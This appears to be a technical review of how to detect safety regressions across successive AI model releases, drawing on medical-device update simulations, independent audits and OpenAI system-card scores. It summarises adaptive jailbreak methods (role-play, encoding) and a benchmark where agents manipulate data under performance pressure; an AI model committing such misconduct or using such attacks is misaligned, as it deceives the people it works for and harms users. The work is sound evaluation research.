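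China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, uses the last registered version of medical software as the reference, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If retraining on new data changes performance by a statistically significant amount, the maker must submit the new version for review. Otherwise the maker handles the change internally. The reference stays fixed between registrations, which limits drift. But a maker with a small test set will seldom find a significant difference, so the rule has the same flaw as passing a release because a step test found nothing.

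### Simulated updates to medical software

The most direct evidence on the choice of reference comes from Feng and colleagues, who simulated software that makes a yes-or-no diagnosis. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. At each time point the developer proposed a new version, which was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

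They compared six policies and ran each simulation 50 times:

- The "last-version" policy tests each proposal against the most recently approved version, at the 5% level.
- The "first-version" policy tests it against the original, also at the 5% level.
- Two "all-versions" policies test it against every version approved so far, under an error budget. The stricter one limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time points. The other allows more approvals when versions prove clearly better than an earlier benchmark.
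- The remaining two policies, included for comparison, approve everything or never update.

In the first simulation, the proposed updates gradually got worse over 200 time points by trading sensitivity against specificity. Such trade-offs make bio-creep possible even when every update improves one of the two measures. Under the last-version policy, which approved almost nine updates on average, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Both losses exceeded the 5-point margin, though each proposal was only 2.5 points worse on one measure than the version it would replace. The other testing policies approved about one update each and kept sensitivity near 78%.

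The first-version policy did as well as the all-versions policies here, but not in the second simulation. The original version in that simulation had a sensitivity of only 69.7%. Proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement. Under the first-version policy, the developer could replace a good version with a much worse one, because both were better than the original. The policy approved 42 updates and finished with a sensitivity of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for the last-version policy. Its average sensitivity over the whole period was 76.6%, barely better than the 76.2% from approving everything.

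The last-version policy probably succeeded here because the declining proposals did not improve any measure. It failed in the first simulation because each proposal did improve one. Neither reference is safe by itself, since one allows standards to decline gradually and the other allows a developer to give up earlier gains. The all-versions policies finished within about 0.2 points of the better single-reference policy in both simulations.

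The table gives sensitivity for all four simulations in which Feng and colleagues compared the full range of policies. The last two columns show averages over time because those simulations were about how quickly each policy adopted good updates.

| Policy | Gradual decline, final | Rise and fall, final | Training on more data, average | Large improvements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
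| Last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| All versions, strict budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| All versions, renewable budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |

### The cost of caution

Comparing each proposal with every approved version delays improvements. In the third simulation the developer retrained the same model as data accumulated, so nearly every proposal was an improvement. Average sensitivity was 92.2% when everything was approved, about 10 points higher than under the all-versions policies. Most of this gap comes from requiring any test at all, since the last-version policy was also 8 points behind. By the end, all the policies that allowed updates had reached about 95%, because a large enough improvement eventually passes even a strict test.

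Feng and colleagues made the fourth simulation harder for the cautious policies. The developer always built on the most recently approved version and proposed a version 4% better, so a slow approval also delayed later improvements. The all-versions policies averaged 1.4 to 1.8 points less than the last-version policy. The size of the final gap is unclear. The preprint's text reports an average difference of 4% between the final versions under the renewable-budget and last-version policies, but its table gives both a final sensitivity of 80.2%. If the table is right, the renewable-budget policy delayed the gains but didn't reduce them.

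Fifty runs are enough to show a 7-point decline, but not to establish that a policy almost never fails. A policy that made no bad approvals in 50 runs could still have a nearly 6% chance of making one in any given run. The case for the all-versions policies therefore rests more on the mathematical proof that they stay within their error budgets, and that proof assumes a constant population.

The last simulation tested that assumption. Every proposal was worse on average than the version in use, but performance rose and fell in cycles. When the cycles coincided, so that the proposal was always worse, the strict all-versions policy still worked. When they didn't coincide, an inferior proposal could look better for a while, and the policy sometimes approved it. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. The cycles exaggerate that gap because the final time point happened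 to favour the original. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 68.7% with the policy and 71.2% with the original.

Feng and colleagues conclude that their all-versions policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that full automation may therefore not be the solution, and that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

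### When the population changes

In 2020, Feng proposed a method for changing populations. It considers a range of approval policies, from ones that approve updates readily to ones that require much more evidence, and gives more weight to those that would have performed well on the data so far. It can also have the software abstain from a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty.

When old data no longer predict new performance, abstaining provides protection that a hypothesis test can't. If an error carries a loss of up to 1, abstaining carries a loss of 0.10 and the margin is 0.05, the method keeps the average expected loss at or below 0.15. In simulations and on real data, it learned to abstain more when performance often dropped and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable.

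The guarantee holds only if the population changes by a limited amount from one period to the next. That assumption is reasonable for hospital patients but may not hold for attacks on a language model, because a new jailbreak can spread within days. The method also needs a fresh, correctly labelled sample from every period. A chatbot might abstain by refusing a request or sending it to a human reviewer. That would limit the harm from a bad release, but refusing too many harmless requests could be a serious drawback.

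### Re-using one test set

The 2019 simulations tested every proposal on new patients. A developer who reuses one test set has a further problem, because later versions can become fitted to the set as each result gives information about it. Suppose a release fails on 25 of 500 attack prompts, and the developer trains the next one to refuse exactly those 25. If nothing else changes, the measured failure rate falls from 5% to zero, although the rate on new attacks could still be about 5%. This false improvement could also hide a real decline in safety. Comparing with the first release wouldn't help, because that release wasn't trained on the prompts.

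Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by telling the developer only whether each version passed. The developer can still react to those results. Each test doubles the number of possible pass/fail histories, and the developer might propose a different version after each history. Over ten tests, this gives 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all of them sets the level of each test at about 0.005%. To keep 80% power, the evaluator would need roughly 3.6 times as many prompts as for one test at the 5% level, compared with 1.9 times for ten tests fixed in advance.

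The paper reduces this problem by re-using the error allowance. When a version passes, the allowance for its test goes to later tests. In the extreme case, a developer who expects every update to pass can assign the whole 5% to the first test and carry it forward after each success. Every test then runs at 5% until the first failure, after which no allowance is left for later updates. The researchers also account for the correlation between the test results of similar successive versions, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. In their experiments, these methods controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved considerably more good updates than earlier methods.

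A safety team may find the pass-or-fail restriction hard to accept, since it usually wants to read the failures to fix them. Once the team reads them, the guarantee no longer applies. A practical solution is to keep one set of prompts for finding and fixing problems and a separate private set for comparing releases. Re-using the private set keeps the advantage of paired tests, and an occasional fresh sample can show whether scores on the private set have become inflated.

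### How far this applies to language models

Both weaknesses can affect chatbots. They have a trade-off between harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, like the one that made the last-version policy fail. And a developer who compares each new release with a weak first release could lose most of the progress made since then and still pass.

The numbers don't transfer so easily. A 5-point margin may suit software that misses a fifth of cases, but it would let a 5% attack success rate double. The simulations also used true diagnoses, whereas a safety score depends on a grader that makes mistakes. And 200 time points is far more than any model line has had. But the damage in the first simulation came from only nine approvals, which a developer that releases most of what it trains could reach in a few years.

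AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can retest old releases without harming anyone. They can run every earlier release on the same new prompts as the latest one, so a change in attacks or grading affects all of them. They can also include a copy of the model without safety training, the equivalent of a placebo group, to check that the evaluation can still detect an unsafe model.

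A developer can also compare a new release with all earlier ones, running each comparison at the full 5% level with no correction for the number of earlier releases. The new release must pass every comparison, so an unacceptable one gets through only if it wrongly passes a comparison it should have failed. But a good release has more chances to fail. With a true failure rate of 5%, a 2-point margin and 1,500 separate prompts per run, an equally safe release passes one comparison 80% of the time, but passes all nine only about 40% of the time. Raising the number of prompts to about 2,700 per run brings the chance of passing all nine back to 80%. The developer also has to keep the old releases working, which is harder when part of the system, such as a safety filter, has been replaced.

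## What independent audits of model generations found

Since 2023, researchers outside the AI companies have tested successive model releases. Most of their studies cover two or three releases per model line. That can be enough to show that one release is worse than another, but is weak evidence about a slow decline.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The study that drew attention to the problem compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested seven types of task and found both improvements and declines. Cacioli reports that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the study's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Random variation in the answers can't explain falls this large.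 The study also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and Kaplan reports the figures as 2.8% and 7.0%.

It is harder to say what got worse, because both scores can change when the model's underlying ability hasn't. Working code fails a direct-execution test if the model puts an explanation or formatting marks around it. On a yes-or-no test about primes, a model that switches its usual answer from yes to no will gain or lose accuracy depending on the share of primes in the test.

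Chishti and colleagues saw the formatting problem when they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. Some models added explanations when told to return only code, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but with so few runs the difference could have been chance. They ran the tests by hand on the public website and reported examples but no rates. The models came from different size tiers, so they don't form one ordered series.

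### Four open model lines

*The Moving Target* has the most regular design. It tested all twelve models, three each from the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma lines, on the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, social bias and safety, and a higher score is better on all of them. Each score is an average over three prompt wordings.

With four lines, five benchmarks and two steps per line, there were 40 changes between neighbouring generations. Their average size, ignoring direction, was 8.0 points. To find out how large it would have been if nothing had changed, the researchers ran a simulation:

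1. For each line, benchmark and prompt wording, they pooled the answers of all three generations into a single rate of correct answers.
2. They drew a random score for each generation at that rate, so that the generations differed only by chance.
3. They averaged the scores over the three wordings and calculated the average size of the 40 steps.

Over 5,000 repetitions the average step was 2.2 points, and only one repetition in a thousand gave more than 3.3.

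The researchers don't call this a significance test, because the simulation treats all answers as independent. Every generation answered the same items, which makes the real noise smaller than the simulation's, but each model also answered three wordings of each item, which makes it larger. The researchers had kept only totals, not individual answers, so they couldn't work out which effect was stronger. They report the result as a ratio, with the real changes 3.6 times as large as the simulated ones.

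That ratio is large enough that the problem does not overturn the result. If the three wordings added no information, the expected step would rise by a factor of √3, to about 3.8 points, still less than half the observed step. The result also held when the researchers left out any one benchmark or any one line (6.4 to 9.4 points), and when they kept only the steps where the model stayed the same size (7.7 points).

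Nineteen of the 40 steps, or 47.5%, were declines. That share means little by itself, since chance alone would make about half the steps declines if nothing had changed. Six of the 19 declines were 2 points or less. Together, these results suggest that scores moved a lot and in both directions.

Some of the changes in score may not reflect changes in trustworthiness. Qwen's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between two models of the same size released about three months apart. A real loss of that size seems unlikely, and a change in how the model formats its answers could partly explain the drop. All the models had at most 12 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, so the figures may not carry over to large commercial models.

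### A decline that step tests would have missed

The audit's scores include a real example of a decline that every step test misses. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, the three Qwen generations scored 71.3%, 66.0% and 61.7%. The table below treats each score as a single run on 200 separate items.

| Comparison | Change | Standard errors | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 | −5.3 points | 1.1 | 0.13 |
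| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | −4.3 points | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5 | −9.6 points | 2.0 | 0.02 |

Neither step is significant at the 5% level, but the total change is.

This illustrates the problem but is poor evidence that Qwen became less safe. The series is one of 20 in the table, chosen here after the fact because it fits the pattern. If the 20 series were independent and none had really changed, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one total fall this large. The score is also only a proxy for safety, because it measures how often the model's yes-or-no answers matched labels that a rule had derived from toxicity ratings, not how often the model wrote something harmful.

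A step test would have done better on XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The same three models scored 74.2%, 65.5% and 63.7%, and a one-sided test would have flagged the larger first drop.

### Text and image attacks

Attack success rates are closer to what a safety team tracks. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had 26 professional testers write 726 attack prompts, half of them text only and half combining text with an image. The researchers gave the same prompts to four models and later to their four successors. People rated the harmfulness of every answer on a five-point scale, producing 82,256 ratings.

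| Model line | Image attacks | Text attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% | 19% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% | 9% to 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% | 62% to 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% | 39% to 34% |

In the GPT line, image attacks succeeded three times as often on the new model, but text attacks succeeded slightly less often. A developer who tested only text would have seen a small improvement. The rise for images is better supported than the fall for text. If each of the 363 prompts of each kind counts once, the rise is more than six standard errors and the fall is about 1.2.

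The baseline is in some doubt, however, because the paper's text gives GPT-4o much lower rates (6.7% for image attacks and 4.3% for text attacks) than its table does. On those lower figures, both kinds of attack became more successful. The paper's statistical model of the harm ratings supports the table, since it shows expected harm from GPT rising for image attacks and falling for text attacks.

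The raters also changed, from 17 people in the first phase to 12 in the second. If the second group was stricter, every new model would look worse. This can't explain the whole pattern, because two model lines got worse and two got better, but it makes the size of each change uncertain. In the statistical model, comparisons between phases have a standard error about four times as large as comparisons within the first phase.

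The new GPT and Claude models also gave fewer outright refusals than the old ones. Ford and colleagues point out that a refusal counts as harmless on their scale, so a model can score well by declining to answer.

### Attacks that adapt to the model

A fixed set of prompts doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve against a new release. Mitra (2026) tested adaptive attacks in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. His program starts from 400 harmful requests and repeatedly modifies them, for instance by adding role-play or encoding the text. It sorts the results into 288 cells by strategy, encoding and type of harm, and keeps the most successful attack in each cell. He ran it three times, with different random seeds, against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. A small language model judged the answers.

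| Share of attacks | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted attacks: model did not refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Adapted attacks: answer was harmful | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Original 400 requests: answer was harmful | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The first version of the paper called the top row the attack success rate. Mitra later reserved that name for answers that the judge also rated harmful, which reduced the rates by half or more. The ranking of the generations stayed the same.

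He also withdrew the claim that the differences were statistically significant. With three runs per model, there are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. Even when every run on one model is worse than every run on the other, as with Gemma 3 and Gemma 2, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The first version had reported about 0.03 because of a software error.

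The unmodified requests provide better statistical evidence. The rise from 5.2% to 11.3% between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 is about three standard errors, even without pairing. The main uncertainty is the judge's reliability. When Mitra gave a larger model 46 answers that the small judge had labeled harmful, the larger model gave only 34 of them the same label.

Adapted attacks also rarely worked on other generations. When Mitra replayed the attacks developed against each generation on the others, between 1.4% and 7.9% succeeded. The attacks developed against Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 but no more than 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. An evaluator who reused these old attacks would have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer, although new attacks on Gemma 3 succeeded more often than new attacks on any other generation.

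The overall rates hide large changes that differ by type of harm. Success on cybercrime requests was 47% for Gemma 2, 83% for Gemma 3 and 2% for Gemma 4. For misinformation the figures were 17%, 80% and 53%, so Gemma 4, the safest generation overall, was much worse than Gemma 2 in this category.

*The Moving Target* tested the same Gemma 1, 2 and 3 models and found no such decline. Gemma 3 scored 69.8% on ToxiGen, compared with 68.3% for Gemma 2, and the two were within a point of each other on XSTest. Answering yes-or-no questions about toxic statements and resisting attacks are evidently different skills, so a series of scores on one can't replace a series on the other.

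### Agents and generated code

Two other studies measured harm that arises without a malicious user. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) covers models doing office tasks under pressure to meet a performance target. In one scenario, the model prepares a journal submission and may have an incentive to manipulate the data. The study ran nine pairs of old and new models through the same 40 scenarios, each with two forms of instruction.

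The rate of misconduct fell in five pairs of model versions and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. Gemini's rate fell by 11.8 points, but with about 80 runs per model, even that drop could have been due to chance. Four language models graded the runs, and no human checked the grades.

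*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) studied security flaws in code that models write for ordinary requests. The team collected 380,800 programs from 32 models in seven lines, each with three stages, and ran each program against an attack. In every line, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the earliest did. But the newest commercial models were worse at avoiding certain memory and integer errors that their predecessors had handled.

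The results from Santos de Moura and colleagues also show the risk of generalising from one model line. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues used the same tasks to measure the gap between how often code works and how often it is also secure, across four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. The gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only open line in that study. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five other open lines, and the gap narrowed in all of them.

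### How much individual answers change

Scores for individual questions can move in opposite directions, just as category scores can. Cacioli measured this with the reliable change index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. He applied it to his 2,000 exam questions, with ten answers to each. The index is the change in a question's share of correct answers divided by the standard error of that change. A value above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as a reliable change.

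Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the average score rose by only 2.8 points, but 15.3% of the questions reliably improved and 12.7% reliably worsened. The median change among these questions was nine answers out of ten, which is too large to be noise, so at least 14% of all the questions went from almost always wrong to almost always right, or the reverse.

The evidence is less clear for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. A difference of only two answers in ten counted as reliable, because Cacioli used the same standard error for every question, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. For a question that a model answers correctly half the time, two sets of ten answers from the same model will differ by two or more about half the time. Many of the Llama changes were larger, with a median of five answers in ten, so some are surely real.

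The paper also gives two totals for the number of Llama questions that changed, 426 and 591. The discrepancy affects a check in which Cacioli randomly shuffled the version labels. In 95% of the shuffles, at most 229 questions improved, and the same limit applied to declines. The total of 591 includes 321 improvements and 270 declines, both above the limit, while the total of 426 includes 220 and 206, both below it. Either way, the limit is close to half of 426 plus an allowance for chance, so the check mostly tests whether changes lean in one direction, not whether they exceed the noise.

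### Predicting which answers get worse

Evaluators could check a new release with far fewer prompts if they could predict which items it would do worse on. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a predictor in six updates of open models, using exam questions, mathematics and programming. Among items that the old model had answered correctly, they tried to predict which ones the new model would get wrong.

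One possible signal is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other signals compare the two versions, for example by how much the probabilities they assign to the same text differ. The researchers scored each signal by how often it ranks a newly failing item above one that is still correct, so guessing would score 0.5.

Confidence worked best on exam questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on the main set. Comparisons between versions were more often useful on hard mathematics and programming, but the best signal varied from one update to the next, and combining several signals rarely helped.

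The predictions were also much weaker in realistic conditions, where a company using a model usually doesn't know which answers the old version got right. Without that information, the score for confidence on exam questions fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems) on a set of 164 programming problems.

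These tests all measured correctness in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They give no reason to think an evaluator could safely skip part of a safety test because a signal indicates low risk. Running the items on both releases is still the dependable way to find which ones got worse.

### What two or three releases can show

Several of these studies emphasize that safety did not improve steadily from one generation to the next, but chance alone would often produce the same pattern. Three scores that differ only by chance will change direction two-thirds of the time, and four will do so 11 times out of 12. In *The Moving Target*, 11 of the 20 series changed direction and four fell at both steps, compared with about 13 and about three expected from random ordering. The audits are informative because of the size of the changes.

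Comparing two well-measured releases can show that one is worse than the other, as with image attacks on GPT-5, but not whether the change is part of a trend. A third release adds little, because the middle score affects both changes between successive releases. In an ordinary regression on three scores, the slope must exceed 6.3 times its standard error to be significant in a one-sided test, compared with 2.35 times for five scores.

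Combining results from many model lines can show how common declines are, but the lines in these studies are not a random sample. Researchers choose models they can access, and a surprising decline may be easier to publish than a steady improvement. The studies also cover too few releases to identify the cause of a decline. Gemma 3 was larger than Gemma 2 and was the first in its line to accept images, and Mitra could not separate the effects of these changes from those of differences in training.

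None of the audits could have detected the slow decline that step tests miss. A model line that loses one point per release drops only 2 points from the first release to the third. With 200 items per run and scores near 65%, as in the Qwen series, the standard error of the total change is 4.7 points. Detecting a 2-point loss with 80% power would take roughly 7,000 separate items per run.

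## What developers report from one release to the next

Outside auditors seldom test more than three releases of a model line. Developers can test every release, and some publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists safety scores for five successive reasoning models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A sixth, GPT-6 Astra, followed in September.

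Many of these scores come from Production Benchmarks, a set of tests OpenAI built around real conversations in which its models had not yet given ideal answers. Failure rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. The score is the share of answers that comply with the company's content policy. OpenAI tests the models without the extra filters that protect ChatGPT users.

### What each card compared

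OpenAI has changed how it describes declines over the series. In November 2025, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported "light regressions" without saying whether they were larger than chance would explain. A month later, the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the GPT-5.2 models as generally "on par with or better than" their predecessors. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was the first to mention statistical significance, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentioned it again, but neither names the test used for these scores. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, which covers a faster model that ChatGPT used for everyday questions, marks significant changes with an asterisk and says they were identified with the exact paired McNemar test.

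The last two cards in the table are OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT's models, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| New release | Main comparison | Test named | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | None | "Light regressions" on hate, harassment and sexual content |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | None | On par or better |
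| GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | None | On par, with two significant improvements |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | None | On par; declines in "most categories" not significant |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Exact paired McNemar | Significant declines on gore and sexual content |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Previous thinking models | None | Similar, except on gore |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | None | Comparable, except on gore and sexual content |
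| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | On par or better |

Nearly all of these compare a release with the one just before it, even when the same table in the card includes scores for older releases. In the August card, OpenAI defines "comparably" as having no statistically significant difference. It doesn't state a margin for how much worse a score could be and still count as comparable, so these verdicts don't establish non-inferiority.

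### Two references, two verdicts

GPT-5.1 Instant had two predecessors, the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI reported that the new model beat the August version on every evaluation in the main table. It did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). A comparison with only the August version would not have shown these declines.

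OpenAI also ran small live trials in which some users got the new model. In these trials, as on the benchmark, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on emotional reliance than the October version and better than the August one, although the comparison with the October version had low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance benchmark but better in the live trial, with high statistical confidence. OpenAI says that the benchmark consists of long conversations close to a worst case, while the trials measure ordinary use, so both results could be right.

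In the next card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant but better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. It blamed some of the errors on the grader and said the rest looked like a real decline on some illicit requests. The comparison with the October version is useful, but it also makes the decline sound milder.

The August 2026 card allows more comparisons of this kind, because OpenAI printed scores for four earlier versions:

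| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |

The new model did worse than the June update on gore and sexual content, but better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant in all three categories. The declines marked with asterisks in the GPT-5.5 Instant card did not last long, because scores recovered by a large margin in May.

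The card describes the third row, sexual content involving minors, as comparable with June, but its failure rate rose from 0.9% in May to 7.8% in August. The printed scores are consistent with a set of about 115 prompts, with one failure in May and nine in August. If the two runs used separate prompts, a rise that large has a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. However, May's score was the best of the earlier ones and was probably partly due to luck.

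### Four small declines in a row

The July card lists scores for all five reasoning models on a test that gives the model an image and text that together ask for erotic content the policy forbids. The score fell from each model to the next, but OpenAI didn't flag the decline in the card's verdicts. The last column gives the number of failures if the test set has 800 items, which is about the smallest size that fits the first two scores.

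| Release | Score | Failures in 800 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.999 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.998 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.990 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.987 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.986 | 11 |

In March, OpenAI wrote that minor regressions in this category "had low statistical significance". In April and July, it described minor regressions on the image tests as not statistically significant. With 800 separate items, those statements are correct. The largest step, from two failures to eight, has a one-sided p-value of about 0.055, and the other steps are far from significant. But the cumulative change from one failure to eleven has a p-value of about 0.003.

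This series stands out partly because it is one of 15 content-safety series in the July card that run from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol. A Bonferroni correction for all 15 raises its p-value to just under 0.05. The failure rate also remained low, at 1.4%, but it had risen roughly tenfold in four steps, and OpenAI had reason to call each step minor in that release's card. In September, OpenAI reported that two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did significantly better on this test than their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

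A second series in the July card had a large drop followed by a small one. In this evaluation, a simulated user holds a long conversation about self-harm, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. GPT-5.4 scored 0.977, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.856. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 1.2 points below GPT-5.5, but its failure rate is about six times GPT-5.4's. A statistical test would need to count conversations rather than messages, and the card doesn't give the number of conversations.

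### The gore scores

In the July card, OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to earlier ones "with the exception of gore". The gore policy covers graphic or gratuitously gory content, but not violent role-play or help with violence. The scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol are 0.800, 0.877, 0.831, 0.800 and 0.708. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT further restricts gore for users OpenAI believes may be under 18.

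The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but it may be 65, because all the printed gore scores, including those of two smaller GPT-5.6 models, match a whole number of passes out of 65. The table's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol against each earlier release assume 65 prompts and treat them as separate.

| Reference | Its score | Change to GPT-5.6 Sol | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.800 | −9.2 points | 0.11 |
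| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.831 | −12.3 points | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.877 | −16.9 points | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.800 | −9.2 points | 0.11 |

The changes in the first and last rows would not be significant at the 5% level, but the change from GPT-5.2 clearly would be. GPT-5.2 had the best score of the four, which exaggerates the contrast. With 650 prompts in the set, even the change from GPT-5.5 would be almost four standard errors, and the choice of reference would hardly matter.

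A paired test would also need the number of outcomes that changed in each direction. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on six more of the 65 prompts than GPT-5.5 did. If six prompts got worse and none improved, the two-sided p-value is 0.03. If seven got worse and one improved, it is 0.07. A developer could show which p-value applies by printing both counts beside each score.

The extremism scores have the same problem. GPT-5.4 scored 1.000 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.925. If the set has 53 prompts, as the printed scores suggest, GPT-5.5 failed four of them, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.125. With twice as many prompts and eight failures, it would be below 0.01. OpenAI said that declines were not significant "for most categories" but did not name the exceptions.

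### Whether the Astra card continues the series

The Astra card reports on Production Benchmarks again but now calls the score the "safe completion rate". OpenAI states that Astra performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. According to *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gore is the only category where scores are not yet close to the maximum.

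For gore, "on par with or better" is a low standard, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest score of the five reasoning models. A model that matched its 0.708 would meet that standard and still fail more than twice as often as GPT-5.2. Similarly, OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the self-harm conversations, but this doesn't show whether Astra has regained GPT-5.4's level.

The Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, so readers can test the differences between models. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.5 resisted 11.5% of attacks (8.3% to 14.9%), GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% (3.6% to 8.1%) and Astra 97.3%. The fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is about 2.8 standard errors. But OpenAI says attacker models wrote these prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to score badly. If more of the attacks targeted GPT-5.6 Sol than GPT-5.5,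 that alone could explain the fall.

Astra's advantage is partly built in for the same reason. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks. This makes the improvement more credible, though attacks adapted to Astra could still reverse it, as new attacks reversed Gemma 3's.

### Replaying real conversations

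To estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use, which tests with hard prompts can't measure, OpenAI simulates the release before it happens. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, has GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and uses an automated grader to label violations. It compares the result with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that distortions from the replay affect both models.

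OpenAI applied a two-sided Fisher's exact test to each category at the 0.1 level, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Two changes were significant at that level. Violations involving sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and bad responses on mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

If OpenAI tested ten categories and nothing had changed, it could expect about one false alarm at this significance level, with roughly a one-in-four chance of two or more. Two flagged changes in opposite directions are therefore weak evidence that either is real. The lenient threshold makes sense for a first screening if someone retests the flagged categories on a larger sample.

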